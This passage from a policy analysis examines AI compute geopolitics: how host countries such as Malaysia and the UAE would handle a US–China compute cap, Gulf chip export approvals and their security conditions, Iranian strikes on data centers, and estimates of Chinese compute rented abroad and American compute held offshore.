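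Like Malaysia, Thailand depends on American trade. In November 2026 it signed a joint statement with Washington on its own reciprocal trade agreement, according to Bangkokbiznews' *“ศุภจี” เผยลงนามร่วม ART สหรัฐฯ* (2026). The United States is Thailand's largest export market, and those exports support more than 1.25 million jobs. Thailand also faces embarrassment because unnamed sources linked a company behind its national AI effort to the Super Micro smuggling case.

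Indonesia has fewer data centers at stake than Malaysia, which accounts for more than half of the capacity under construction in a group of countries that also includes Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam, according to the market research firm DC Byte. But Indosat bought its Nvidia chips for a Chinese customer, so some Indonesian projects may depend on Chinese demand as heavily as Malaysian ones. Lee says Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia are less wary of Chinese technology than Vietnam and the Philippines, which see China as a military threat.

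### A host's choices under a US–China cap

A treaty between the United States and China could not bind Malaysia without its consent, so Malaysia would be outside a compute cap unless it joined. Staying out would suit its neutrality and might attract companies that wanted less scrutiny. But Malaysia would gain little freedom over American chips, because American export law already applies to them in Johor. It would have more freedom over Chinese-made chips, which would have to count toward a cap and which Washington cannot control through licenses.

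Malaysia would probably cooperate with a compute cap in practice without formally joining it. Admitting inspectors would be the easiest part, especially if Washington and Beijing asked together, because Malaysia would not have to take sides. This has some precedent, since a BIS official visited a site in Johor in 2024 and the Malaysian trade ministry carries out its own verification visits.

Choosing the inspectors would be more contentious. ByteDance would not want American officials in its server halls, and Microsoft would not want Chinese officials in its own. Malaysian officials could count the chips and report the totals to both governments. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, has already proposed a confidential reporting system for the American rule that would let the authorities identify affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. Malaysia would first need its disclosure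 law in force and extended to Chinese-made chips. It could ask for something in return, such as faster chip licenses, modeled on the promise in Article 5.2 to take cooperation into account.

Switching off a tenant would be much harder. Suppose the United States says that a Chinese company is 10 days into a forbidden 36-day run in Johor, and China denies it. When the Megaspeed allegations appeared, Malaysian ministers asked for evidence or a formal request, and Johari said of suspected re-exports, "We cannot simply accuse." But Malaysia announced its notice to operators the day after the United States formally listed the companies. Malaysia would therefore probably respond quickly to a formal American finding that named the tenant and the building.

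Malaysia's response might still be too weak to stop the run. Advice to an operator would not force it to shut down, and a minister who is unsure which law applies may wait for the attorney general. An agreement could avoid that delay if Malaysia passed a law in advance that let it suspend a tenant when a defined trigger was met and compensate the operator. Malaysia should be able to bear the economic cost, since stopping one cluster for a few weeks would disrupt far less than CIMB's worst case. Chinese retaliation could cost more, because Beijing would have a single, highly visible decision to punish.

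If China accused an American company of a forbidden run in Johor, Malaysia would be far less likely to act. The United States licenses AI chip exports to Malaysia and sets tariffs on Malaysian goods in one of the country's largest export markets, so ministers would almost certainly wait for Washington to agree before cutting the company off. Chinese negotiators therefore have good reason to expect Malaysia to cut off only Chinese tenants, and to insist that a joint body confirm a violation before any host acts on it.

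## American chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia want to own large AI clusters, whereas Malaysia mostly provides sites for foreign companies. The two Gulf states also invite American companies to run chips on their territory, so a campus in Abu Dhabi can hold both an Emirati company's chips and chips that an American company uses for its own customers. If the United States broke a compute cap, it would matter who runs the chips, because only those run by American companies are already under American control.

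### The agreements of May 2025 and the first licenses

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, to be built with American companies. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for access to Nvidia chips, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The lead developer is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president.

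The campus's first project is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI said it could serve up to half the world's population from the cluster, according to Capacity Media's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE*. This suggests OpenAI planned to use it mainly for inference, though the same chips can train models.

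Saudi Arabia launched its own state-backed company, Humain, the same month. Humain and Nvidia planned up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, which would take several hundred thousand chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026).

None of these announcements authorized a shipment. The Trump administration had just dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, but older rules still required a license for every sale of advanced chips to either country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The Commerce Department gave Gulf companies their first large approvals on November 19, 2025, when it allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

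Both companies had wanted far more chips than the United States approved. G42 had sought 100,000 a year. Humain announced on the day of the approval that it planned to buy 600,000 for use in the United States and Saudi Arabia, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*. The approval covered less than 6% of the number Humain planned to buy.

Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a data center of about 100 megawatts. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, assumes about 500,000 chips per gigawatt, which implies 70 megawatts for the same number of chips. The two estimates probably allow different amounts of power for cooling and other equipment. If a GB300 counts as about 2.3 H100s, like the B200, each approval covers roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. A single well-networked cluster of that size could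 finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 37 days at 40% utilization.

### Chips delivered and projects announced

Neither company has published a full count of the chips it has received. According to Just Security, only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42 by July 2026. Humain received at least some Nvidia Blackwell chips in December 2025. By September 2026, it was running a cloud service on Nvidia B300s and a separate system on AMD chips.

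In October 2026, Humain announced an order for about 27,000 more Nvidia chips. Around 6,000 are B300s due in the last quarter of 2026, and the other 21,000 are next-generation Vera Rubin chips that should start arriving in mid-2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The order may need another American approval. If a Rubin chip counts as more than 1.4 GB300s, the order alone exceeds the 35,000 GB300s that Commerce allowed in 2025.

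*Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reports that Humain has set aside 50 megawatts of the Rubin chips for an unnamed American client. A Saudi company would own the chips, and an American company would use them. In November 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, announced a larger project of the same kind with Humain, a 500-megawatt data center. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) still described it as a future project a year later.

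Microsoft is the clearest case of an American company running its own chips in the Gulf. Microsoft says it accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has less than a third of the H100's peak 16-bit speed. In September 2025, the Commerce Department let Microsoft ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. Based on peak 16-bit speed, that is about 8,400 GB300s, much less than G42's allowance.

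Work on the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE was almost finished in October 2026. An executive at a state AI company told El Colombiano, in *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, that construction had "never stopped" during that year's war with Iran. In October 2025, Varghese reported in *New update on Stargate UAE* that the partners had no confirmed dates for the remaining 800 megawatts.

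The following table converts these projects into H100-equivalents. Where only the power capacity is known, it assumes 35,000 GB300s for every 100 megawatts.

| Project | Owner or main user of the chips | H100-equivalents | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's older chips, UAE | Microsoft | About 7,000 | Installed by 2025 |
| Microsoft's GB300s, UAE | Microsoft | About 19,000 | Licensed in September 2025 |
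| G42's 2025 approval | G42 | Up to 80,000 | First batch delivered by July |
| Humain's 2025 approval | Humain | Up to 80,000 | Some delivered and running |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | G42 and its American partners | About 160,000 | Nearly finished in October |
| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | G42 and its American partners | About 800,000 | No confirmed date in 2025 |
| xAI with Humain | xAI | About 400,000 | Announced |

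Adding up the rows could count some chips twice, because G42 may put its approved chips into Stargate UAE. Far less capacity is known to be running than has been announced.

Control of Stargate UAE depends on how the partners divide the work. G42's subsidiary Khazna is developing the buildings. If G42 also owns the chips while Oracle runs the machines for OpenAI, an American company controls who can use them, but an Emirati company can still close the data center.

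### License-free chips in the UAE since July 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a group of countries that includes many American allies. Some press coverage described advanced chips as license-free for the whole country, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* points out. In fact, BIS kept the license requirement and exempted a list of recipients, which Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out:

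- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027

The rule sets no limit on how many chips these recipients may import, whereas the chips approved for G42 in 2025 would have filled only about half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. BIS also promised to look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

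G42 and Core42 must become American companies by the April deadline or apply to keep their status. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. That would give Washington more authority over the company and change its home state from the UAE to the United States without moving any chips.

Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment, and Just Security predicted that the Saudis and other countries in the region would ask for it. On November 23, 2026, the US government approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, more than eight times Humain's allowance. Up to 200,000 of them are for data centers owned by American companies, according to Wilkins in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined*.

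### The security conditions and what they could stop

The 2025 approvals required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gives no details of them. Soliman, who supports the sales, asked the department in January 2026 to publish the requirements so that companies would know what to build. In its account of the numbers, Microsoft likewise calls the safeguards in its licenses "stringent" but doesn't list them. Outsiders have to reconstruct most of the conditions from company announcements and press reports.

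G42 and Humain must report to BIS, but what they must report is secret. A useful report would list each chip's serial number and location, so that BIS could compare deliveries with the machines on site and notice a gap like the one at Megaspeed. Such reports would discourage diversion, but they would not reveal Chinese remote access unless the companies also reported their customers. They would not protect against an American breach of a cap, because they go to the government that would be committing it.

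The rules for screening customers are partly public. According to Conventus Law, the July rule exempts a shipment from licensing only if the recipient and all end users are on the approved list, and exporters must still check every party and the intended use. The 2025 licenses also limited Chinese remote access, but the wording of those limits is secret. Just Security argued in July that the limits stopped applying to G42 once it no longer needed licenses.

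That argument is weaker now than it was in July. BIS kept its separate restrictions on particular uses and users in force for the UAE, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 is one of them. A supplier therefore needs a license to send chips to a G42 data center that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP, even though G42 is on the approved list. Screening can stop a Chinese company that rents openly, but a well-disguised front company might still get through, and OpenAI or xAI could train a forbidden model as approved customers.

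The evidence for limits on Chinese equipment comes mainly from press reports. Reuters describes the UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China only in general terms. Times of AI, a weaker source, reports that G42 had promised to divest from Huawei. Removing Chinese network equipment would close one possible route for stealing model weights, but it would not stop a bribed employee from copying them. Neither the Commerce Department's statement nor the July rule limits Chinese staff in data centers, so any such limit must be in a confidential document.

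The requirements for physical security are secret too. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), protects its data centers with guards, fences, cameras and alarms, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). These measures make it harder to steal a server or a drive containing model weights. They don't prevent a customer from logging in from China, and guards are unlikely to resist the host country's police.

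More is known about G42's Regulated Technology Environment, the system in which it runs American chips, because G42 has promoted it. The company says it developed the system under the guidance of both governments and that BIS guidelines cover it. According to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*, the system's controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, an American government catalog of security measures such as access limits and activity logs. Following those principles is a weaker assurance than passing an independent audit.

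In February 2026, G42 announced plans to add continuous monitoring. G42 says the monitoring would verify where chips are and who physically controls them, and would use cryptography to track how much computing each cluster does. The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* reports that Jacob Helberg, an American undersecretary of state, said the approach could be "unprecedented".

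If the system works as described, it could quickly reveal a missing chip and expose a hidden customer, and its logs might show someone copying weights. A month-long training run should be easy to see in the records of compute use, but the system would treat an American company's run as authorized work. G42 runs the system, so American officials have to trust G42's records or find a way to check them.

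None of these conditions could physically stop the UAE from confiscating the chips. The July rule might make confiscation easier to defend under American export law. UAE government agencies are approved recipients, so moving a company's servers to a ministry would not by itself require an advanced-chip license. Washington would have to object on other grounds, such as the American company's property rights.

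### G42's ties with China

American officials have worried for years that China could obtain sensitive technology through the Gulf. In the dispute over the 2025 licenses, the State Department hinted at concerns about sending such technology to the UAE, and members of Congress repeated warnings from American intelligence agencies about the UAE's wider relationship with China. Just Security suggests that G42's reported links to Huawei may have contributed to the State Department's caution.

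There is little evidence of a continuing problem at G42. The reports of its links to Huawei cite no published American finding that documents them, and the UAE has since promised to cut its AI ties with China. But the UAE appears to have made no new commitments about China in exchange for the July rule. G42's owner is a senior security official whose government deals with Beijing on many other matters, so the company's promises depend on Emirati foreign policy.

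American ownership would address part of this concern by giving American regulators and courts a parent company to question, but the buildings, power supply and most of the staff would remain in Abu Dhabi.

### Iranian attacks on data centers in 2026

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Within days, drones directly hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

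AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers far enough apart that a local accident should affect only one. Drone strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. Several Emirati banks had outages at the same time, but The National could not confirm that the strikes caused them (*Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026).

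AWS first estimated that restoring power and connectivity would take at least a day. Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. In September, AWS said it could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of the UAE zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Some customers lost data permanently, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

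The disrupted services were mostly ordinary storage, databases and virtual servers, so the attacks provide little evidence of how a similar attack would affect a large training cluster. Such a cluster would probably be more fragile in one respect, because other sites could not easily take over its work.

Iran has threatened Stargate UAE specifically. In April, its armed forces released a video with a map of the site. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, warned in October that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed.

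Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE is revising its plans in response. Four of them said the 5-gigawatt campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering air defenses, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. The first phase is to go ahead with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

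Dispersing the chips would make them harder to destroy but less useful for the largest training runs. Under the table's assumptions, a single 200-megawatt site could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 18 days but would need six months for one of 10^27 FLOP. The original campus could do the larger run in about a week if all its chips were on one network. Underground halls would also be harder for foreign inspectors to count from satellite images, although power lines and cooling equipment would still reveal some of them.

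### The dispute over the agreements

Soliman argues that the United States needs more total compute to stay ahead of China and can get some of it by building with partners in the Gulf. He says American companies could serve Asia and Africa from there, and the region would develop on American rather than Chinese technology. He thinks the first 35,000 chips matter less than the legal route they opened for much larger sales.

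His argument is strongest for chips that American companies use. A GB300 serving the Emirati government keeps a customer away from Huawei, but it would add to American capacity in a breakout only if the UAE agreed to reassign it.

Electricity is the other main attraction. Andrea Zanon, an adviser to business and government leaders, argues in The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) that the UAE can build quickly because state-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. In the United States, projects totaling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection. The UAE is building a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centers and a solar and battery project that should deliver a steady gigawatt from 2027.

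The full campus would still need about a quarter as much electricity as the whole country used in 2025. Building there may also save little time. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States, according to an economic model cited by Just Security. A six-month wartime delay would more than cancel that lead. With slightly higher building costs and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment each year, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States in the same model. For a $30 billion project like Stargate UAE, that insurance would cost $150 million a year.

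Just Security objects most strongly to the loss of American leverage. It argues that the July rule gave away control over compute for very little in return and will increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy. The article also connects the decision to a stake worth half a billion dollars that Sheikh Tahnoun bought, before the 2025 approvals, in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The timing does not prove that the purchase influenced the approvals, but it makes the policy easy for a future Congress or president to attack.

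The objection is right about the direction of the change but probably overstates its size. G42's exemption expires in April 2027 unless G42 becomes American or BIS renews its status, and G42 will need to replace its machines every few years. BIS can also limit remote access under the November rule. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Hancock that he expects Nvidia to honor its Gulf contracts, probably with more attention to how customers use the chips.

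The host country's leverage would grow with the share of American compute on its soil. If American developers came to rely on several gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, the UAE could demand concessions by delaying a power connection or a permit. It could also stop an American training run that broke a cap, but this would be a serious risk for a country that relies on American forces and that Iran has recently attacked. The UAE would therefore probably let the run continue unless the US government asked for it to stop.

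## How much compute each country's firms use abroad

By late 2026, Chinese firms probably rented 1.0 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents outside China, or 20% to 30% of all the compute they could use. American firms probably already had more than that outside the United States at the end of 2025, but this overseas compute was only 9% to 18% of their much larger total. Both estimates are rough inferences from chip sales, satellite images and press reports, because the cloud companies that know more keep it secret. When Aqib Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), none would tell him what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China.

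### Estimates of China's rented compute

Some analysts state how much rented chips add to the compute China already has. Others give rented chips as a share of everything China can use, which is always a smaller percentage. If *a* is the addition and *s* is the share, then

s = a ÷ (1 + a) and a = s ÷ (1 − s)

Rented compute that adds 60% to a country's own compute makes up 37.5% of its total, and an addition of 80% makes up 44%. A share of 24% corresponds to an addition of 32%. If a country attempting a breakout could put all its compute into one training run, losing the rented part would make the run take longer by the same percentage as the addition.

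*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), a post on the blog The Substrate, gives the lowest of the main estimates, about 670,000 H100-equivalents. This would increase China's compute by about 60%. King based the estimate on investigative reporting on Chinese rentals and meant it as a lower bound, but the true figure could be lower because press reports often describe clusters that are still planned.

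To find an upper bound on the compute China could rent abroad, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates chip companies sold from 2022 through 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services, which left about 16 million. Subtracting the compute that leading American AI developers use left 11 million, and examining the remaining buyers more closely lowered the total to about 9 million. China could reach this number only by renting every chip on the market. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate.

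The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, uses the same number to argue for the bill that would give BIS authority over cloud services. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* gives the increase as "at least 60 percent in 2026" and cites King's post in an endnote, so the figure is not a separate estimate.

Zakaria's estimate in ChinaTalk is higher, with a median of 1,026,000 H100-equivalents and a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. He used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range and adds up the results. The inputs included clusters that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia, and others in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. He applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. Among the known sites, a ByteDance cluster that Oracle runs in Johor contributed the most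 uncertainty.

By ChinaTalk's own count, its roughly one million rented chips would raise China's compute by about 57%, although King writes that they would raise it by at least 80%. In that count, Zakaria estimated that China had about 460,000 H100-equivalents from legal foreign purchases, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers, for a total of about 1.8 million.

The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that remote access would supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of that year and 31% by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which summarizes a Deutsche Welle report. About three-quarters of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents out of 4.6 million in 2026, and 2.8 million out of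 8.8 million in 2027. The totals include Chinese-made chips, legal imports and smuggled chips.

The table below puts these estimates and ChinaTalk's revised figure from November on one scale. Quantities are rounded, and some are calculated from the published shares.

| Estimate | Rented abroad (H100-equivalents) | Rest of China's compute | Addition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King, May 2026 | 0.67 million | 1.1 million | 60% | 37.5% |
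| King on ChinaTalk's figure | 1.0 million | No more than 1.3 million | At least 80% | At least 44% |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.0 million | 1.8 million | 57% | 36% |
| Institute for Progress, for the end of 2026 | 1.1 million | 3.5 million | 32% | 24% |
| Institute for Progress, for the end of 2027 | 2.7 million | 6.1 million | 45% | 31% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million | 4.8 million | 25% | 20% |

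### Why the shares differ

Apart from King's, the estimates for 2026 are fairly close on how much compute China rents. They differ mostly on how much it has at home, where the highest figure is more than four times the lowest.

King's figure for China's own compute probably leaves out smuggled chips. Publicly alleged smuggling came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts that at roughly a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies a little over 1.1 million legal and domestic chips, close to King's figure. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.8 million, the same as ChinaTalk's. King's 670,000 rented chips would then add 38% to China's own compute instead of 60%, and their share of the combined total would fall to 27%.

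Timing explains some of the remaining gap, since China kept acquiring chips between April and the end of the year. But it is hard to see how China's own stock could have almost doubled, from 1.8 million to 3.5 million. David Feith, in a Hudson Institute text, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. That is at most about 370,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of the increase would have to come from other Chinese manufacturers, imports, smuggling or a broader way of counting.

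Market research on computing power inside China gives a lower figure. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that International Data Corporation (IDC) and the server maker Inspur put China's "intelligent computing power" at 2,576.5 exaflops in 2026. An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. Adding 1.1 million rented chips would make the rented share 30%. The 24% and 20% estimates may therefore be somewhat low, though IDC and Inspur could easily have missed smuggled chips.

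ChinaTalk also checked its April total from the demand side. Nick Corvino estimated that China's AI companies would need 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly the same as Zakaria's figure. The two worked independently, but ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis describes its method as the less precise one. Halving the assumed chip utilization doubles the estimate. The method also checks only the total, not the share held abroad, because a workload needs the same compute whether the chips are in Johor or Inner Mongolia.

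The number of rented chips is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's April range of 600,000 to 1.8 million gives shares of 25% to 50% if the rest of its count is right. Its November article reports that the sites in Johor and on Batam with likely Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. A pool of 1 million in April should therefore have grown to well over 1.2 million by November. The April median was probably too high, or it included clusters still under construction.

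Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centers from satellite images, a model of their cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips available at the time. By this method, its *Huawei Horinger* puts a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The sites in Johor and on Batam that Chinese firms probably rent added more than eight times that capacity in ten months. Cooling equipment shows how much computing a building can support but not who rents the chips, so analysts have to identify the tenants from contracts and company filings.

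ChinaTalk converts each chip to H100-equivalents by its peak 8-bit speed, which may overstate China's compute even if the chip count is accurate. Zakaria doubts that Chinese-made chips always deliver their advertised performance. If they delivered half of it, China's total would shrink by 452,000 H100-equivalents and the rented share in the April count would rise from 36% to 43%. The April count also includes some older chips that have broken down.

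Communication delays matter when a training job joins clusters in different countries, but not when it runs inside one Malaysian data center. Zakaria argued in April that such delays would probably keep China from using its rented pool for large training runs, but in its November model ChinaTalk treats that pool as especially useful for frontier training.

Reliance on overseas compute also varies by company, which the national share does not show. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centers than other developers do. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said that losing all overseas compute could stretch the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

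### China's share after the November rule

The Institute for Progress made its forecast before the United States restricted remote access in November 2026. It expected China's total compute to grow by 4.2 million H100-equivalents in 2027, with rented chips supplying about 40% of the increase. The rule could block much of that growth even if existing tenants kept all the compute they rent. If rented compute stayed at 1.1 million H100-equivalents while the rest grew as forecast, it would make up about 15% of the total at the end of 2027, instead of 31%.

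The research firm SemiAnalysis had expected slower growth even without the rule. It predicted that Chinese cloud companies would double their overseas leasing to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, according to ChinaTalk. That is about 3.2 million H100-equivalents, at the 800,000 per gigawatt used for the Gulf projects. The Institute for Progress expected almost as much by 2027.

Early signs suggest that the rule is having some effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report of excess computing capacity in Asia since the United States tightened the rules on renting to Chinese firms. Unused capacity may still be under contract, though. In May, Carnegie Endowment (2026) described Chinese customers in Southeast Asia reserving compute for five to seven years. A count based on contracts could include these chips until the early 2030s,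 even if the customers lost access to them in February 2027.

### What the study of 775 projects measured

For the United States, the most detailed evidence is Richardson and colleagues' study of 775 projects. In it, American operators account for 48%, by value, of data center projects outside the United States. The share of American compute that is abroad is a different measure and is far lower.

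Richardson and colleagues searched for projects in 193 countries during the second and third quarters of 2024. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects" such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. If that produced nothing clear, they tried Google and industry databases. They read the underlying articles and announcements, and recorded nothing from the AI summaries alone. They found projects in 123 countries, together worth $360 billion.

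The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or machines. They initially labeled well-known cloud and hardware companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Huawei and Alibaba, as operators, then checked each case.

Investment served as a proxy for compute because most chip counts were secret. Counting projects equally would have given a ministry's server room the same weight as a Microsoft data center campus. American companies operated only 18% of the projects by number, but theirs were much larger than average. Among projects reported to involve AI, they operated 27% by number and 56% by value.

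Money is a poor measure of computing power. The method assumes that a dollar buys the same compute everywhere, but large buyers get discounts, and construction and imported equipment cost more in some countries than in others. A billion dollars spent on ordinary storage counts as much as a billion spent on AI chips. Projects with unpublished budgets add nothing to the value-weighted total. This omission probably favors American companies, which tend to announce large investments, over Chinese companies and secretive governments.

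The operator is unknown for 36% of the sample's value, so the American share could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. If the unknown projects resemble the identified ones, it is 75%. The sample ends before the Gulf agreements of 2025 and most of the recent growth in Johor.

### The American share abroad today

American-controlled compute here means AI chips that American companies own, operate or rent as the main user. It includes a Saudi-owned cluster reserved for an American developer, but not an American-designed chip that a French company owns and uses.

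Epoch AI's data on who owns AI chips don't show where the chips are. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google's own chips alone equal almost 4 million H100s, and that OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their compute from cloud providers. King attributes about 80% of the world's advanced AI compute to American cloud providers, but that figure includes Epoch AI's "Other" category, which covers Nvidia's remaining customers around the world.

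Small corrections to these totals can matter a lot for a compute cap. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its estimates after counting some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice. The error had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is 5% of the world total and roughly equal to all the compute China rents.

Epoch AI also estimated that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). If this split is by location, the remaining 15% was in other countries. If the study of 775 projects is a fair guide, American companies controlled between 48% and 75% of that 15%, or 7% to 11% of the world's compute. Together with the 70% at home, this would put between 9% and 14% of American-controlled compute offshore.

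The 15% estimate for China may be too high, because ChinaTalk's April count of chips inside China is 9% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. If the six-point difference were in third countries, the American offshore share would be 13% to 18%. The full range for the American offshore share, 9% to 18%, corresponds to 1.4 to 3.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

A different measure of world capacity puts a much higher share of American compute abroad. Richardson and colleagues start from a Synergy Research Group figure for capacity in the United States and estimate that Washington may have a legal claim on 76% of the world's compute. On those numbers, 22 of the 76 percentage points, or 29% of the American total, would be abroad. Synergy's figure probably includes ordinary cloud servers, which companies place near their users around the world. AI chips are more concentrated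 in the United States, so the lower range is probably more accurate for AI.

Some of these chips also appear in the Chinese estimates. The Carnegie Endowment reports that American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new compute. A chip that Oracle operates in Johor for ByteDance falls in the American total because Oracle controls it and in the Chinese total because ByteDance uses it, so adding the two countries' offshore totals would count it twice.

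### A low and a high case for 2030

Existing chips will barely affect the share in 2030, because companies are adding new ones so quickly. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that American production in 2026 will be about 6.89 million B300-equivalents. That is roughly 16 million H100-equivalents, almost as many as the whole industry sold in the previous four years.

The two cases below are calculations from stated assumptions, not forecasts. They measure capacity in gigawatts because companies usually announce projects that way, and they assume that a gigawatt supports the same amount of compute everywhere. ChinaTalk expects the United States to have 56 gigawatts of total data center capacity by the end of 2026. Both cases assume that half of it, 28 gigawatts, runs AI chips for American companies. In the low case, these 28 gigawatts grow 41% a year and quadruple by the end of 2030.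 In the high case, power shortages slow growth to 26% a year, and capacity reaches 2.5 times its 2026 level by the same date.

| American-controlled AI capacity, end of 2030 | Low case | High case | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 112 GW | 70 GW | 28 GW multiplied by 4 or 2.5 |
| Gulf | 0.5 GW | 4 GW | Low: first phase of Stargate UAE and half of the American-owned capacity approved in Qatar. High: all of both, xAI's Saudi project and 2 GW more in Abu Dhabi |
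| Southeast Asia | 0.7 GW | 2 GW | Low: $21 billion at $30 billion per gigawatt, the price of Stargate UAE. High: about three times as much |
| Europe | 4 GW | 10 GW | Round assumption |
| India | 1 GW | 5 GW | Round assumption |
| Japan | 1 GW | 3 GW | Round assumption |
| Other countries | 1 GW | 4 GW | Round assumption |
| Total abroad | 8.2 GW | 28 GW | Sum of the regions |
| **Share abroad** | **7%** | **29%** | Total abroad ÷ all American-controlled capacity |

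The figures for the Gulf and Southeast Asia start from announced projects, approvals or spending. Those for Europe, India and Japan are much weaker because public announcements there seldom show how much of a project is for AI or who will use it. India is especially unclear, since it is among the countries where Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Halving the three figures in the high case lowers the American share abroad from 29% to 21%, and doubling them in the low case raises it from 7% to 11%.

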